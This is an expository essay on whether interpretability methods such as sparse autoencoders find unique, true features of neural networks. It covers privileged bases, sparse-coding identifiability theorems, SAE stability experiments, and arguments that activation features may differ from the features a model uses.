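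That verdict depends on how much of the network we want to explain. Suppose the earlier layers count the adults in a picture to get $h_1$ and the children to get $h_2$. The first half of the computation is then easy to describe using the separate counts, and the second half using the total, $u_1$. The number of adults minus the number of children, $u_2$, helps with neither half. A sensible researcher would report $h_1$, $h_2$ and $u_1$ and leave out $u_2$, even though nothing in the table makes $u$ a worse set of coordinates than $h$. Simplicity is a reasonable guide here, but relying on it requires an assumption about what makes a good description, which we can't derive from the weights.

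### Privileged bases

So far we have ignored how the layer computes $h$. Suppose it takes two numbers $p$ and applies ReLU to each, so that $p = (3,\ -1)$ becomes $h = (3,\ 0)$. In the other coordinates, $p$ becomes $(2,\ 4)$, the sum and difference of 3 and $-1$. ReLU leaves both numbers unchanged, so converting back gives $(3,\ -1)$ instead of the correct $(3,\ 0)$.

This means that we cannot rotate the numbers before ReLU, rotate them back afterwards, and have the same network. The only invertible linear changes that pass through ReLU unharmed are reorderings and positive rescalings:

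$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Mp) = M\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p) \ \text{ for all } p$$

holds only if $M$ has a single positive entry in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. These are the differences in order and scale that we were already willing to overlook. A layer with such an elementwise nonlinearity has what Olah calls a privileged basis. He compares it to a processor that operates on bytes, which encourages programmers to store related information in the same byte instead of scattering it across memory.

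A privileged basis gives us a reason to prefer $h$ in the toy example. Setting $u_1$ to zero required $h_2 = -1$, a value that ReLU never outputs. The later layers can process this value, but one could fairly object that the result is weak evidence about how the network normally works. But $u_1$ is still a quantity the network computes. In terms of $p$ it is $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(p_2)$, which is longer but equally accurate. We can describe the network's activations in rotated coordinates, even though ReLU prevents us from rewriting the network itself in them.

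Besides, the architecture's privileged axes are the neurons, and if many neurons are polysemantic, those axes are not the features. As Olah says, an activation function encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

A transformer's residual stream lacks even this encouragement. The stream is a running vector that each layer reads from and adds its result to. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that layers read and write only through matrices. Take any invertible matrix $R$ and replace

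$$s \to Rs, \qquad W_{\text{read}} \to W_{\text{read}}R^{-1}, \qquad W_{\text{write}} \to R\,W_{\text{write}},$$

where $s$ is the stream. Each layer then reads $W_{\text{read}}R^{-1}Rs = W_{\text{read}}s$, exactly as before. The new network has different weights and computes the same function.

Real transformers also normalise the stream, usually with a method that treats coordinates individually to a small extent. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that does not, so the stream can be rotated, but not stretched, without changing what the network computes. When they applied a random rotation to a trained model with 200 million parameters, its test loss of about 3.02 changed by much less than it varies between random seeds.

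But the coordinates of a trained stream differ from one another. In the original model, a typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates. Elhage and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which is high when extreme values are common. If features pointed in random directions, the kurtosis should be about 3, as for a Gaussian. It was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

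Elhage and colleagues provisionally attribute the special coordinates to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update of each weight separately and so depends on the coordinates. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, whereas Adam gives a different one. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with random rotations inserted between the residual stream and the layers, and these performed as well as the original. So the special coordinates are real and easy to find, but the network does not need them. A measurement can therefore single out directions because of how the network was trained rather than what it represents.

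### What if there is no list to find?

A researcher who has a network's weights is worse off in one respect than the observer in the theorem. The theorem assumes that true factors exist, and Locatello and colleagues could grade their models because they knew the factors behind every image. For a network, we do not know what the true variables are, or even whether there are any. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask what a representation allows an investigator to do, rather than whether it matches the true concepts.

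Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, uses the name "strong feature hypothesis" for the common belief that a list does exist. He accepts a weaker claim, that networks represent many things as directions. The strong hypothesis adds that *all* of the computation consists of operations on such directions, and that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. If this were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network. Olah (2024), in *What is a Linear Representation?*, traces the idea that directions are the meaningful units back to word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

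Smith makes several arguments against more than one part of the hypothesis. One is about when to stop dividing concepts into finer ones. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large enough dictionary could instead learn nine directions, one for each combination, which would make it longer but no more informative. Smith also doubts that the world is made up of simple concepts. For example, it is unclear whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of the breeds.

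A variable may also have a clear role in a program but no meaning outside it. A loop counter, for example, corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so a feature that represents the counter would be hard to interpret for a researcher who looks only at the inputs that activate it.

Finally, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith argues that a system can know something without representing it in any one place. A chess program may choose a move because a long search through later positions gave that move a better result than the alternatives. The choice appears somewhere in the program, but the reason for it may exist only in the search as a whole. Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, and offers the example as proof that such knowledge is possible.

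If some knowledge is spread over a whole procedure, as in the chess example, a list of features will be incomplete, but the features on it could still be unique. The coloured shapes are a more direct problem for identifiability, because either six directions or nine can describe the same activations.

One reader of the post objected that existing techniques probably could not distinguish a network without linear features from one whose linear features people cannot understand. The reply was that a structure with an obvious function that cannot be described by single directions would be evidence against the strong hypothesis, and that researchers had already found features that need more than one dimension. One can always save the hypothesis by defining "feature" more loosely, but that makes it harder to test. Another reader compared features to the quasiparticles of physics, which physicists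 choose because they make a material's behaviour easier to describe. Smith disliked the analogy, but I find it useful because it allows a description to be good without being the only good one.

Smith later commented that he should have been more confident and titled the post "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". He added that strong versions of the hypothesis seem to predict a set of true features that a sufficiently large, well-tuned SAE would converge on, and that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. A failure to converge would be hard to interpret, because the network may have a unique list of features that the method cannot find, or it may have no such list. More data or a better method would help only in the first case.

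### Did interpretability repeat the work on disentanglement?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that the two problems are largely the same and that people interested in AI safety had been slow to notice. Researchers had studied what they called "entangled" representations since at least 2012. The safety community later described similar phenomena as polysemanticity and superposition, and Casper thought much of its work was less novel than it seemed. To illustrate the overlap, he quoted the goals that Locatello and colleagues list for disentangled representations, such as a compact and interpretable structure and the ability to intervene.

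An influential early essay on interpreting image classifiers briefly described disentanglement as essentially the same problem, but remarked that work on disentanglement tended to look for *known* features in generative models. Casper did not see why that mattered, since one can also use an encoder with entangled features as the first stage of a classifier. He has a point about the technique of learning features, but the difference matters a good deal for checking the result, because researchers who already know the features can compare the learned ones against them.

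Many commenters agreed with scasper, some strongly. In the most substantial reply, a commenter argued that different groups often work on the same idea under different names, and that their slightly different perspectives can be useful. This commenter wanted to see an older paper that had made the same points with similar experiments, and thought a resemblance between general concepts was not enough. Someone else defended reinvention because people who work something out again learn how to do it and sometimes find a shortcut. scasper accepted that reframing can be productive but thought that in this case it had caused "generational confusion". He also said that the disentanglement literature had produced valuable methods for building interpretable networks and the safety community had not.

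The request for specifics was fair, and I think the impossibility result would have answered it better than the list of goals. Hyvarinen and Pajunen's 1999 version is directly relevant to anyone who trains an unsupervised method on activations. It is much less informative about what one can learn by reading the weights, and the older literature has no ready-made answer to that question.

The separation has since narrowed. Joshi and colleagues cite both the 1999 result and the theorem of Locatello and colleagues in their discussion of SAEs. Several of the same people contributed to *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which examines when interpretability methods identify and disentangle known concepts, and recommends evaluating these methods on several concepts at once.

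## When does sparsity make a decomposition unique?

An SAE makes two assumptions that the impossibility theorem does not make: activations are sums of fixed directions, and only a few directions are active at a time. Research on sparse coding, which is older than SAEs, splits the question of whether these assumptions leave a single answer into two. The first is whether each activation has only one sparse code when the dictionary is known. The second is whether, when only the activations are known, there is only one dictionary that gives them all sparse codes.

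### One activation, two codes

Take a dictionary of three directions in the plane:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1), \quad d_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, 1).$$

The activation $x = (2, 1)$ then has two exact codes:

$$x = 2d_1 + d_2 = d_1 + \sqrt 2\, d_3.$$

Both codes use two latents, so the number of latents does not distinguish them. The L1 sparsity penalty used by Bricken and colleagues is 3 for the first code and $1 + \sqrt 2 \approx 2.41$ for the second, so training with this penalty favours the second.

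The same happens for every activation $(a, b)$ with $a \ge b > 0$. The penalty is $a + b$ for the first code and only $a + 0.41b$ for the second. Minimizing the penalty therefore gives a unique code that never uses $d_1$ and $d_2$ together, so the code is wrong if the network produced $(2, 1)$ by adding those two features.

This problem does not arise when only one latent is active. The activation $(3, 0)$ is $3d_1$, and no other single direction can produce it.

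### When the dictionary is known

Let $D$ now be the $d \times m$ matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions, each of length 1. Suppose two codes $z$ and $z'$, each with at most $k$ non-zero entries, give the same activation. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. In the example, the difference is $(1, 1, -\sqrt 2)$, which $D$ sends to zero because $d_1 + d_2 = \sqrt 2\, d_3$.

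So an ambiguity requires a set of at most $2k$ directions that is linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. David Donoho and Michael Elad called the size of the smallest dependent set the *spark* of the dictionary. Codes with $k$ active latents are unique if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{spark}(D).$$

Any two of our three directions are linearly independent, but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3 and only codes with one active latent are guaranteed to be unique.

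Finding the spark of a large dictionary can require a search through an enormous number of subsets. The *mutual coherence* is much easier to compute, because it involves only pairs:

$$\mu = \max_{i \ne j} |d_i \cdot d_j|.$$

The spark is always at least $1 + 1/\mu$, so codes are unique if $k < \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$. In the example, $\mu$ is 0.71 and the bound is 1.21, which again allows one active latent.

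This test is too strict for a typical SAE. A standard result called the Welch bound limits how low the coherence of an overcomplete dictionary can be:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m - d}{d(m - 1)}}.$$

With 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least 0.033, so the coherence test can guarantee uniqueness for at most 15 active latents. An SAE of this size may use 40. Its codes could still be unique, since 4,096 directions drawn at random almost surely have a spark of 769, which guarantees uniqueness for up to 384 active latents.

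But the spark condition assumes exact reconstruction, and SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately. A set of directions that is almost dependent then causes nearly as much trouble as a dependent one. The *restricted isometry property* (RIP), introduced by Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao, deals with this by requiring that

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

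for every sufficiently sparse $z$. In words, an activation must have roughly the same length as its code. Suppose this holds with $\delta < 1$ for all vectors with up to $2k$ non-zero entries. If two $k$-sparse codes both reconstruct an activation to within $\epsilon$, their reconstructions differ by at most $2\epsilon$, so

$$\lVert z - z'\rVert \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\sqrt{1 - \delta}}.$$

Checking the property directly is infeasible, because with $k = 40$ and 4,096 directions there are about $10^{170}$ sets of 80 to examine. Theorists instead prove that random dictionaries have it with high probability. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give the usual rule that sparse codes are recoverable if $d$ exceeds a constant times $k \log(m/k)$. For the SAE above, $k \log(m/k)$ is about 185, well below $d = 768$, though the rule does not specify the constant.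 They also point out that this theory assumes the dictionary is known, which is unrealistic for a neural network.

A unique code can also be hard for an SAE to compute. In our example, the code with the lowest L1 penalty gives $d_3$ the coefficient $\sqrt 2 \min(x_1, x_2)$. A single ReLU unit can't compute this because its output is a convex function of the input (it can bend upwards but not downwards), and a minimum isn't convex. Two steps would be enough, since $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that standard SAE encoders do not achieve optimal recovery, and suggest this may be one reason why separately trained SAEs often find different features.

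### When the dictionary is unknown

When the dictionary is also unknown, no condition on $D$ alone can make the decomposition unique. Suppose two features are always active together, in varying proportions. Their activations fill part of a plane, and many pairs of directions in that plane can reproduce them, so the data do not determine which pair the network uses.

Now suppose there are three perpendicular features, and each pair occurs together on some inputs. With enough examples, the activations reveal three planes, one for each pair. The plane of the first and second features meets the plane of the first and third in a single line, which is the direction of the first feature. We can find the other two directions in the same way, because each feature occurs with different partners on different inputs.

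Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved a general version of this idea in 2015. Suppose sparse codes are unique under the true dictionary and the data contain a sufficient variety of combinations of its elements. Then any dictionary of the same size that fits the data equally well with equally sparse codes matches the true one, up to the order and scale of its elements. The theorem applies to exact sparse sums, and it shows that the solution is unique without giving a method for finding it.

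In 2012, Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright gave an efficient algorithm for a narrower problem. They assumed a square dictionary, with as many directions as dimensions, and drew the non-zero coefficients at random. Their result does not cover superposition, where there are more directions than dimensions.

### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) applies this theory to SAEs. It studies statistical identifiability, which it takes to mean, for SAEs, that separate training runs give nearly the same directions and nearly the same codes, up to order and sign.

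Their Theorem 3.2 shows that agreement on the directions is not enough. It states that there is a dictionary for which any encoder, under mild conditions, has a rival that reconstructs activations equally well from equally sparse codes but sometimes activates different latents. For $k = 2$, one such dictionary contains the directions

$$(1, 0), \quad (0, 1), \quad (0.89,\ 0.45), \quad (0.45,\ 0.89).$$

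The activation $(1, 1)$ is the sum of the first two dictionary vectors and also 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Two SAEs could therefore share exactly this dictionary and have no active latent in common on this input.

The theorem proves only that bad dictionaries exist, which Nelson and colleagues acknowledge was well known in sparse coding. The dictionary in their proof is extreme because all its directions lie in a $k$-dimensional space. The rival code may also need negative coefficients, which a ReLU encoder cannot output. For instance, $(1, 0)$ equals 1.49 times the third direction minus 0.75 times the fourth. So the theorem shows that researchers need to compare codes as well as directions, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs are unstable.

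### An isometry condition for the codes that occur

To get a positive result, Nelson and colleagues weaken the RIP. Their *approximate* RIP applies only to sets of latents that the SAE actually uses. For any two inputs, the inequality above must hold for codes on the combined set of latents active on either input.

They prove that two SAEs that satisfy this condition have nearly the same dictionary and codes if

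- each latent is the only one shared by some pair of active sets,
- the coefficients within each active set vary enough,
- the activations are bounded in length, and
- the reconstruction error is small on every input.

The proof works like the example of the three planes. It first matches each active set in one SAE with an active set in the other, because both span nearly the same subspace, and then uses the overlaps between subspaces to match single directions. The bound on the directions is

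$$\lVert d_i - s_i d'_{\pi(i)}\rVert \le \Big(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\Big)\frac{4\sqrt k}{\zeta\sqrt{1 - \delta}}\;\epsilon, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \Big(\frac{2\delta}{1 + \delta}\Big)^2}.$$

Here $\pi(i)$ is the latent in the second SAE matched to latent $i$, $s_i$ is a sign, $\epsilon$ bounds the reconstruction error and $\zeta$ measures how varied the coefficients are. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, so do this bound and a similar bound on the codes.

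How small does the error have to be? The theorem requires

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\zeta(1 - \delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt k\,(\alpha + 2)}.$$

For activations of length 1 and $k = 40$, $\zeta$ can't be much larger than 1 even in the best case, $\delta = 0$, so the error has to stay below about 0.007. On real activations, the SAEs in the same paper have mean squared errors between 0.15 and 0.24. Since the inputs have length 1, the typical error is 0.4 to 0.5, more than fifty times the limit. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that these SAEs are stable, though they may be, since its conditions are only sufficient.

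After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues rewrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics, and found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak. They replaced it and repaired the proof. Lean now verifies the bounds, but not the step showing that the new assumption makes the coefficients varied enough.

### How stable is the modified SAE?

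Nelson and colleagues started their experiments with the TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest readings and sets the rest to zero. They made three changes to it, one after another.

1. The SAE keeps the $k$ readings that are largest in absolute value, so coefficients can be negative. A standard SAE often needs two latents with opposite directions to represent a quantity and its negative, and such pairs have the highest possible coherence.
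2. Training adds a penalty for violating the approximate RIP. For a set $S$ of latents, let $G_S$ be the table of all inner products between their directions, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The penalty is

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_i (\lambda_i - 1)^2 = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_S^2)}{|S|} - 1,$$

which is zero for perpendicular directions. Our three directions in the plane have eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2, so $R = 2/3$.

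3. The encoder corrects its code over five steps instead of computing it in one.

The first change gives an SAE called AbsTopK, the first two give the "identifiable SAE" (iSAE), and all three give iSAE-ME, for multistep encoder.

The first test used artificial activations built from 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions. The experimenters trained several SAEs of each kind from different random seeds, paired up their latents and measured the overlap between active sets, which is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. With random directions, the overlap rose from 0.11 for TopK to 0.49 for AbsTopK and 0.997 for iSAE-ME. A slower, step-by-step search for codes reached 0.91 with the AbsTopK dictionaries, so the main obstacle for AbsTopK was the encoder, not the directions. However, the true coefficients were negative half of the time, which put TopK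 at a disadvantage.

The results were different for real activations, which came from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and DINOv2, a vision model. The experiments again used 4,096 latents, with 40 active at a time.

| SAE | Pythia: squared error | Pythia: similarity of directions | Pythia: overlap | DINOv2: squared error | DINOv2: similarity of directions | DINOv2: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
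| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK SAEs share roughly 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical input. AbsTopK raises this to about 31 on Pythia, but its reconstruction is slightly worse. iSAE-ME has the best reconstruction and the lowest overlap on both models. No variant beats TopK on both reconstruction and overlap, so the abstract's claim of lower error and improved stability holds only if the two improvements can come from different variants or if stability is measured differently. On Pythia, the distance between the codes of two SAEs, relative to their average length, was 0.30 for iSAE-ME and 0.49 for TopK, so iSAE-ME is more stable by that measure.

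The penalty for violating the approximate RIP also did less than the theory might suggest. Adding it to AbsTopK raised the overlap on DINOv2 but lowered it on Pythia. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability comes mainly from the difficulty of training, but they allow that the SAEs may be too small for the data. Another possible explanation is that real activations are not sparse sums of this kind, whereas the artificial ones were constructed to be.

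### Guarantees of finding the true features

Two other papers take on the harder question of structural identifiability, whether an SAE finds the true features. They reach seemingly opposite conclusions.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, assume that every activation is a sum of a few true features with non-negative coefficients. They also assume that the features are nearly perpendicular, that each is reasonably strong when it occurs, and that different features rarely occur together. In the last condition, let $\rho$ be the largest share of one feature's occurrences on which some other particular feature is also active. With $m$ features, they need

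$$\rho \ll \frac{1}{\sqrt m}.$$

They prove that the directions are then approximately unique among all decompositions that meet the same conditions, except that another decomposition may split one feature into several. Unlike most earlier results, this does not require knowing the number of features in advance. But the theorem does not rule out decompositions whose features often occur together, because they do not meet the conditions.

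The condition on $\rho$ is strict. With 10,000 features, any two would have to appear together in far fewer than 1% of the occurrences of each. Features for "car" and "road" would fail this test, and so would "dog" and "animal" if the network represents both, since every dog is an animal. In a simulation with 256 features, the share of features recovered fell sharply as $\rho$ approached $1/\sqrt{256} = 1/16$.

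Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their training algorithm finds the features, which uniqueness alone does not imply. The full algorithm adjusts each latent's bias until the latent is active on a chosen share $p$ of the inputs. In the simplified version, the biases are fixed, the feature directions are random Gaussian vectors, and the latents learn independently of one another. Given enough latents and a suitable bias, at least one latent will align with each feature after a fixed number of steps.

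If each activation contains $s$ equally strong features, the theorem requires roughly $m\,(1/p)^s$ latents, which is 384 million for 384 features with $s = 3$ and $p = 0.01$. In simulations, however, at most three latents per feature were enough. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the independence assumption, because in practice a latent that has learned a feature removes it from the remaining error, which makes other latents less likely to learn it.

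By contrast, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, conclude that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless these are extremely sparse. Their SAE has no biases and no sparsity penalty, and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. They assume that the true features are arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in some small toy models, and argue that the SAE minimises its loss by learning exactly these directions. If $z$ contains the true strengths, the code is then

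$$\mathrm{ReLU}(D^{\mathsf T} D z).$$

In one of their examples, the second and third features have opposite directions and the true strengths are $(0.5,\ 1.0,\ 0.8)$. The SAE's code is $(0.5,\ 0.2,\ 0)$ because the opposite features mostly cancel. Both sets of strengths produce the same activation, so no method that uses only the activation could recover the true ones.

A second example uses three directions spaced 120 degrees apart, with strengths $(0.7,\ 0.5,\ 0.3)$. The three directions add up to zero, so the 0.3 common to all the features cancels, and the best possible recovery is $(0.4,\ 0.2,\ 0)$. The SAE's code is $(0.3,\ 0,\ 0)$, so here the encoder loses the second feature, which was recoverable.

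In the positive half of their result, Cui and colleagues let the probability that each feature is inactive approach 1, so that almost every activation contains at most one feature. Features then can't cancel each other, and the SAE with the true directions returns the true strengths. They also state that this SAE is the only one that minimises the loss when there are as many latents as features.

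That uniqueness claim seems to fail in a simple case. Four features with directions $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ satisfy the theorem's condition that no two directions have a positive inner product. An SAE with these directions reconstructs every point in the plane perfectly, and so does an SAE with all four rotated by 45 degrees, because each opposite pair recovers one coordinate together with its sign. Both have zero loss, however sparse the features are. The loss does not favor sparse codes, so the rotation problem from the impossibility theorem returns. An L1 penalty would solve it here, since the activation $(1, 0)$ has a penalty of 1 with the true directions and 1.41 with the rotated ones.

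The claim about which directions minimise the loss has a similar gap. If there are three true features 120 degrees apart and the SAE has four latents, the four directions above reconstruct the plane better than the true ones do. The examples and a simulation with 200 features in 20 dimensions therefore support the general pessimism more than the formula does. In the simulation, each latent responded to fewer true features as the features became sparser.

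The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Chen and colleagues assume nearly perpendicular features, which cannot form opposite pairs or triangles. In their setting, several features can be active at once without cancelling. Whether SAEs can recover a real network's features depends partly on which of the two geometries is closer to the network's own, which neither theorem establishes.

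### What can be checked on a real network?

The mutual coherence of a trained SAE is easy to compute, but it cannot establish uniqueness with 40 active latents in a dictionary of 4,096. The spark and the full RIP could, but nobody can compute them at this size.

The approximate RIP is the most practical of these conditions, since we can collect active sets from a sample of inputs and calculate the eigenvalues for each pooled set. Nelson and colleagues report only averages of $R$, which were 0.183 for TopK and 0.114 for iSAE on Pythia. For a set of 80 latents, a single zero eigenvalue adds only $1/80 \approx 0.013$ to $R$, so an average of 0.114 does not rule out linearly dependent sets. That average is no cause for alarm either, because random directions would score about 0.10, and their smallest eigenvalue would usually be near 0.46, well above zero. Reporting the smallest eigenvalue instead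 of the average would show whether any pooled sets from the sampled inputs are linearly dependent.

We can also measure the reconstruction error, how much the coefficients vary, and how often any two latents occur together. Someone with the network's weights can run it on as many texts as they like, so a shortage of data need not limit them.

But all these measurements describe the SAE's learned latents, while the theorems concern how often the true features occur together and how close their directions are. We can't measure these properties without already knowing the features. Measuring the latents instead can be misleading. For example, an SAE that has merged "dog" and "animal" into one latent will show no co-occurrence between them, even though the true features may badly violate the condition.

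## Can a good description of activations miss what the network uses?

Suppose an SAE rebuilds a layer's activations almost perfectly from very sparse codes, and no other dictionary does as well. The network's later layers, which SAE training ignores, might still use different variables. In January 2025, a group at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that this mismatch is likely.

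They criticize any method that explains the inputs and outputs of a layer in isolation. These methods include SAEs, the study of single neurons, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Apollo Research defines *features of the activations* as sets of features that "help explain or make manifest the statistical structure" of the activations at particular layers. One way to make this precise is to find the decomposition of each layer that describes its activations in the fewest bits.

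*Features of the model* are those that "the model itself actually thinks in", meaning the units that its computations are organized around. A graph makes this definition precise, with a node for each feature and an edge wherever one feature helps to compute a later one. The features of the model are the ones that make the graph of the whole network simplest, with few edges and separate modules for separate jobs.

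Both definitions select the simplest description, but of different things. Neither guarantees a unique answer, since two graphs could be equally simple. Four counterexamples show that even if each definition gives a single set of features, the two sets can differ.

### A curve that the network ignores

Suppose a network computes some function of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. In the data, every pair $(x, y)$ lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated.

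In a simple version, the curve is a circle and the network computes $x + y$. We can describe each activation with one number, its angle, instead of two. An SAE could have twelve latents, each covering a 30-degree arc. These arcs describe a real pattern in the activations, but the network never computes an angle. It adds $x$ and $y$, so it still returns 7 for $(2, 5)$, which is not on the circle.

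Real data contain far more relationships than a finite network can learn to use. Activations are functions of the data, so many unused relationships will show up in them. Apollo Research concludes that fully understanding a network's activations could be harder than understanding the network. The group also reports that the features its SAEs find depend heavily on the SAEs' training dataset, as we would expect if some latents describe the data.

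### 500 segments where the network uses 100

The next example is a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 latents can approximate it by giving each latent a short segment. But the network uses 100 directions, spaced more widely than the SAE's along most of the curve and more closely along a few important stretches.

The position of a word in a text can produce such a curve. Apollo Research found latents of this kind at the start of GPT-2 small, an early language model. To see what goes wrong, suppose a text has 1,000 positions and each SAE latent covers two neighbouring positions. Suppose also that the network has a separate direction for each of the first 50 positions and divides the other 950 into 50 blocks of 19.

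The SAE then groups positions 1 and 2 together, although the network distinguishes them, and splits positions 51 to 69, which the network treats alike, among about ten latents. Merging latents could fix the second mistake but not the first, so the larger dictionary is not simply a more detailed version of the network's own. The SAE allocates its latents where they most reduce reconstruction error, which may not be where the network's computation requires precision.

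### Colour and shape

The third example is a smaller version of Smith's coloured shapes, with a layer that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers read colour and shape separately, so the model's features are blue, red, square and circle.

Suppose these four features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for a blue square is the sum of "blue" and "square". One later unit reads the colour and another reads the shape. An SAE with four latents can have one for each of the network's features or one for each kind of object. The composed "blue square" latent points halfway between "blue" and "square", and needs a coefficient of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ to reproduce the activation.

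| Description | Latents in the dictionary | Active latents per object | L1 penalty per object | Connections to the two later units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, red, square, circle | 4 | 2 | $2\lambda$ | 4 |
| One latent per kind of object | 4 | 1 | $1.41\lambda$ | 8 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but the composed one has half as many active latents and a lower penalty, so SAE training selects it. Changing $\lambda$ does not help, because the composed dictionary has the lower loss until $\lambda$ is so large that all the latents switch off. But each composed latent carries both a colour and a shape, so the composed description has twice as many connections to the later units, and the two definitions therefore favour different dictionaries.

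A second network could have the same activations at this layer, but later layers with one unit for red squares, another for blue circles, and so on. The data are identical, as with Locatello and colleagues' two generators, so an SAE returns the same dictionary for both networks. That dictionary can match the features of at most one of them. But someone who reads the later weights can tell the networks apart.

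According to a clarification in the post's comments, SAEs do not always learn composed features rather than separate ones. If two sets of features each have $k$ members active at once, the separate description uses $2k$ active latents and the composed one uses $k^2$, which is 2 against 1 when $k = 1$. But if each set has nine features with three active on average, the separate description needs 18 latents with 6 active, and the composed one needs 81 latents with 9 active. A well-tuned SAE would then learn the separate features. The network might still use the composed ones if they made its later computations easier.

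One reader objected that the structure can be seen in the activations without looking at later layers. This is true, because the vectors for blue square and red circle have the same sum as those for red square and blue circle. The reply was that the model may not use this structure even though it is present in the activations.

Experiments on this question depend on knowing the true features, which can be difficult even in a toy model. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* built data from chosen features and trained SAEs on models with two hidden dimensions. The SAEs found combinations of those features instead of the individual features, whatever the learning rate or sparsity penalty. But a reader showed that the intended features of one dataset were not its real ones, and the author agreed that the SAE was not really learning composed features there.

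In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE learned correlated features correctly when the number of active latents was right, and mixed them when it was too low or too high. The paper also concludes that most SAEs in use allow too few active latents. Allowing more would not be enough to separate colour and shape, though, because an SAE that may use two latents per object can still reconstruct everything with one.

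### One direction out of ten

The last example is a layer that approximates $x^2$. It feeds a number $x$ into ten ReLU units and takes a fixed weighted sum of their outputs. The network uses only this sum, which depends on a single direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, so changes along the nine perpendicular directions don't affect the output.

Three units are enough to see the problem. For $x$ between 0 and 3,

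$$x^2 \approx \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2).$$

At $x = 3$ the activation is $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $3 + 4 + 2 = 9$. Adding $(2, -1, 0)$ to the activation, which is perpendicular to the weights $(1, 2, 2)$, leaves the output at $5 + 2 + 2 = 9$.

If $x$ is spread evenly over the interval, PCA finds that the activations vary most along $(0.77,\ 0.59,\ 0.22)$. The direction that the network reads is $(0.33,\ 0.67,\ 0.67)$, 37 degrees away. The activations alone can't identify this direction, because only the output weights determine it.

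To address the objection that anyone could look at those weights, Apollo Research describes a harder version, in which a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 such functions, each with ten neurons. Every neuron takes part in 20 functions on average, and the functions' ten-dimensional spaces overlap. Each of these spaces may contain only one direction that matters. An SAE would return many directions that seem related to some function, so its latents could look meaningful when we inspect the texts that activate them. We might notice the mistake only when we found that the latents interact with the next layer in a very complicated way.

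### SAEs trained on random networks

If latents can look meaningful without matching the network's computation, we need to know whether the usual quality measures would detect the mismatch. One commenter on the post suggested training an SAE on a network with randomised weights. Anything the SAE finds equally well in a random network is not evidence of what the trained network has learned. Bricken and colleagues had already used this control on their one-layer transformer, and the random version received clearly lower interpretability scores.

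Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to larger models. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model,
- the model at the start of training,
- a model with all its weights replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance,
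- a model with the same replacement, except that it kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens, the words or word pieces of a text), and
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time.

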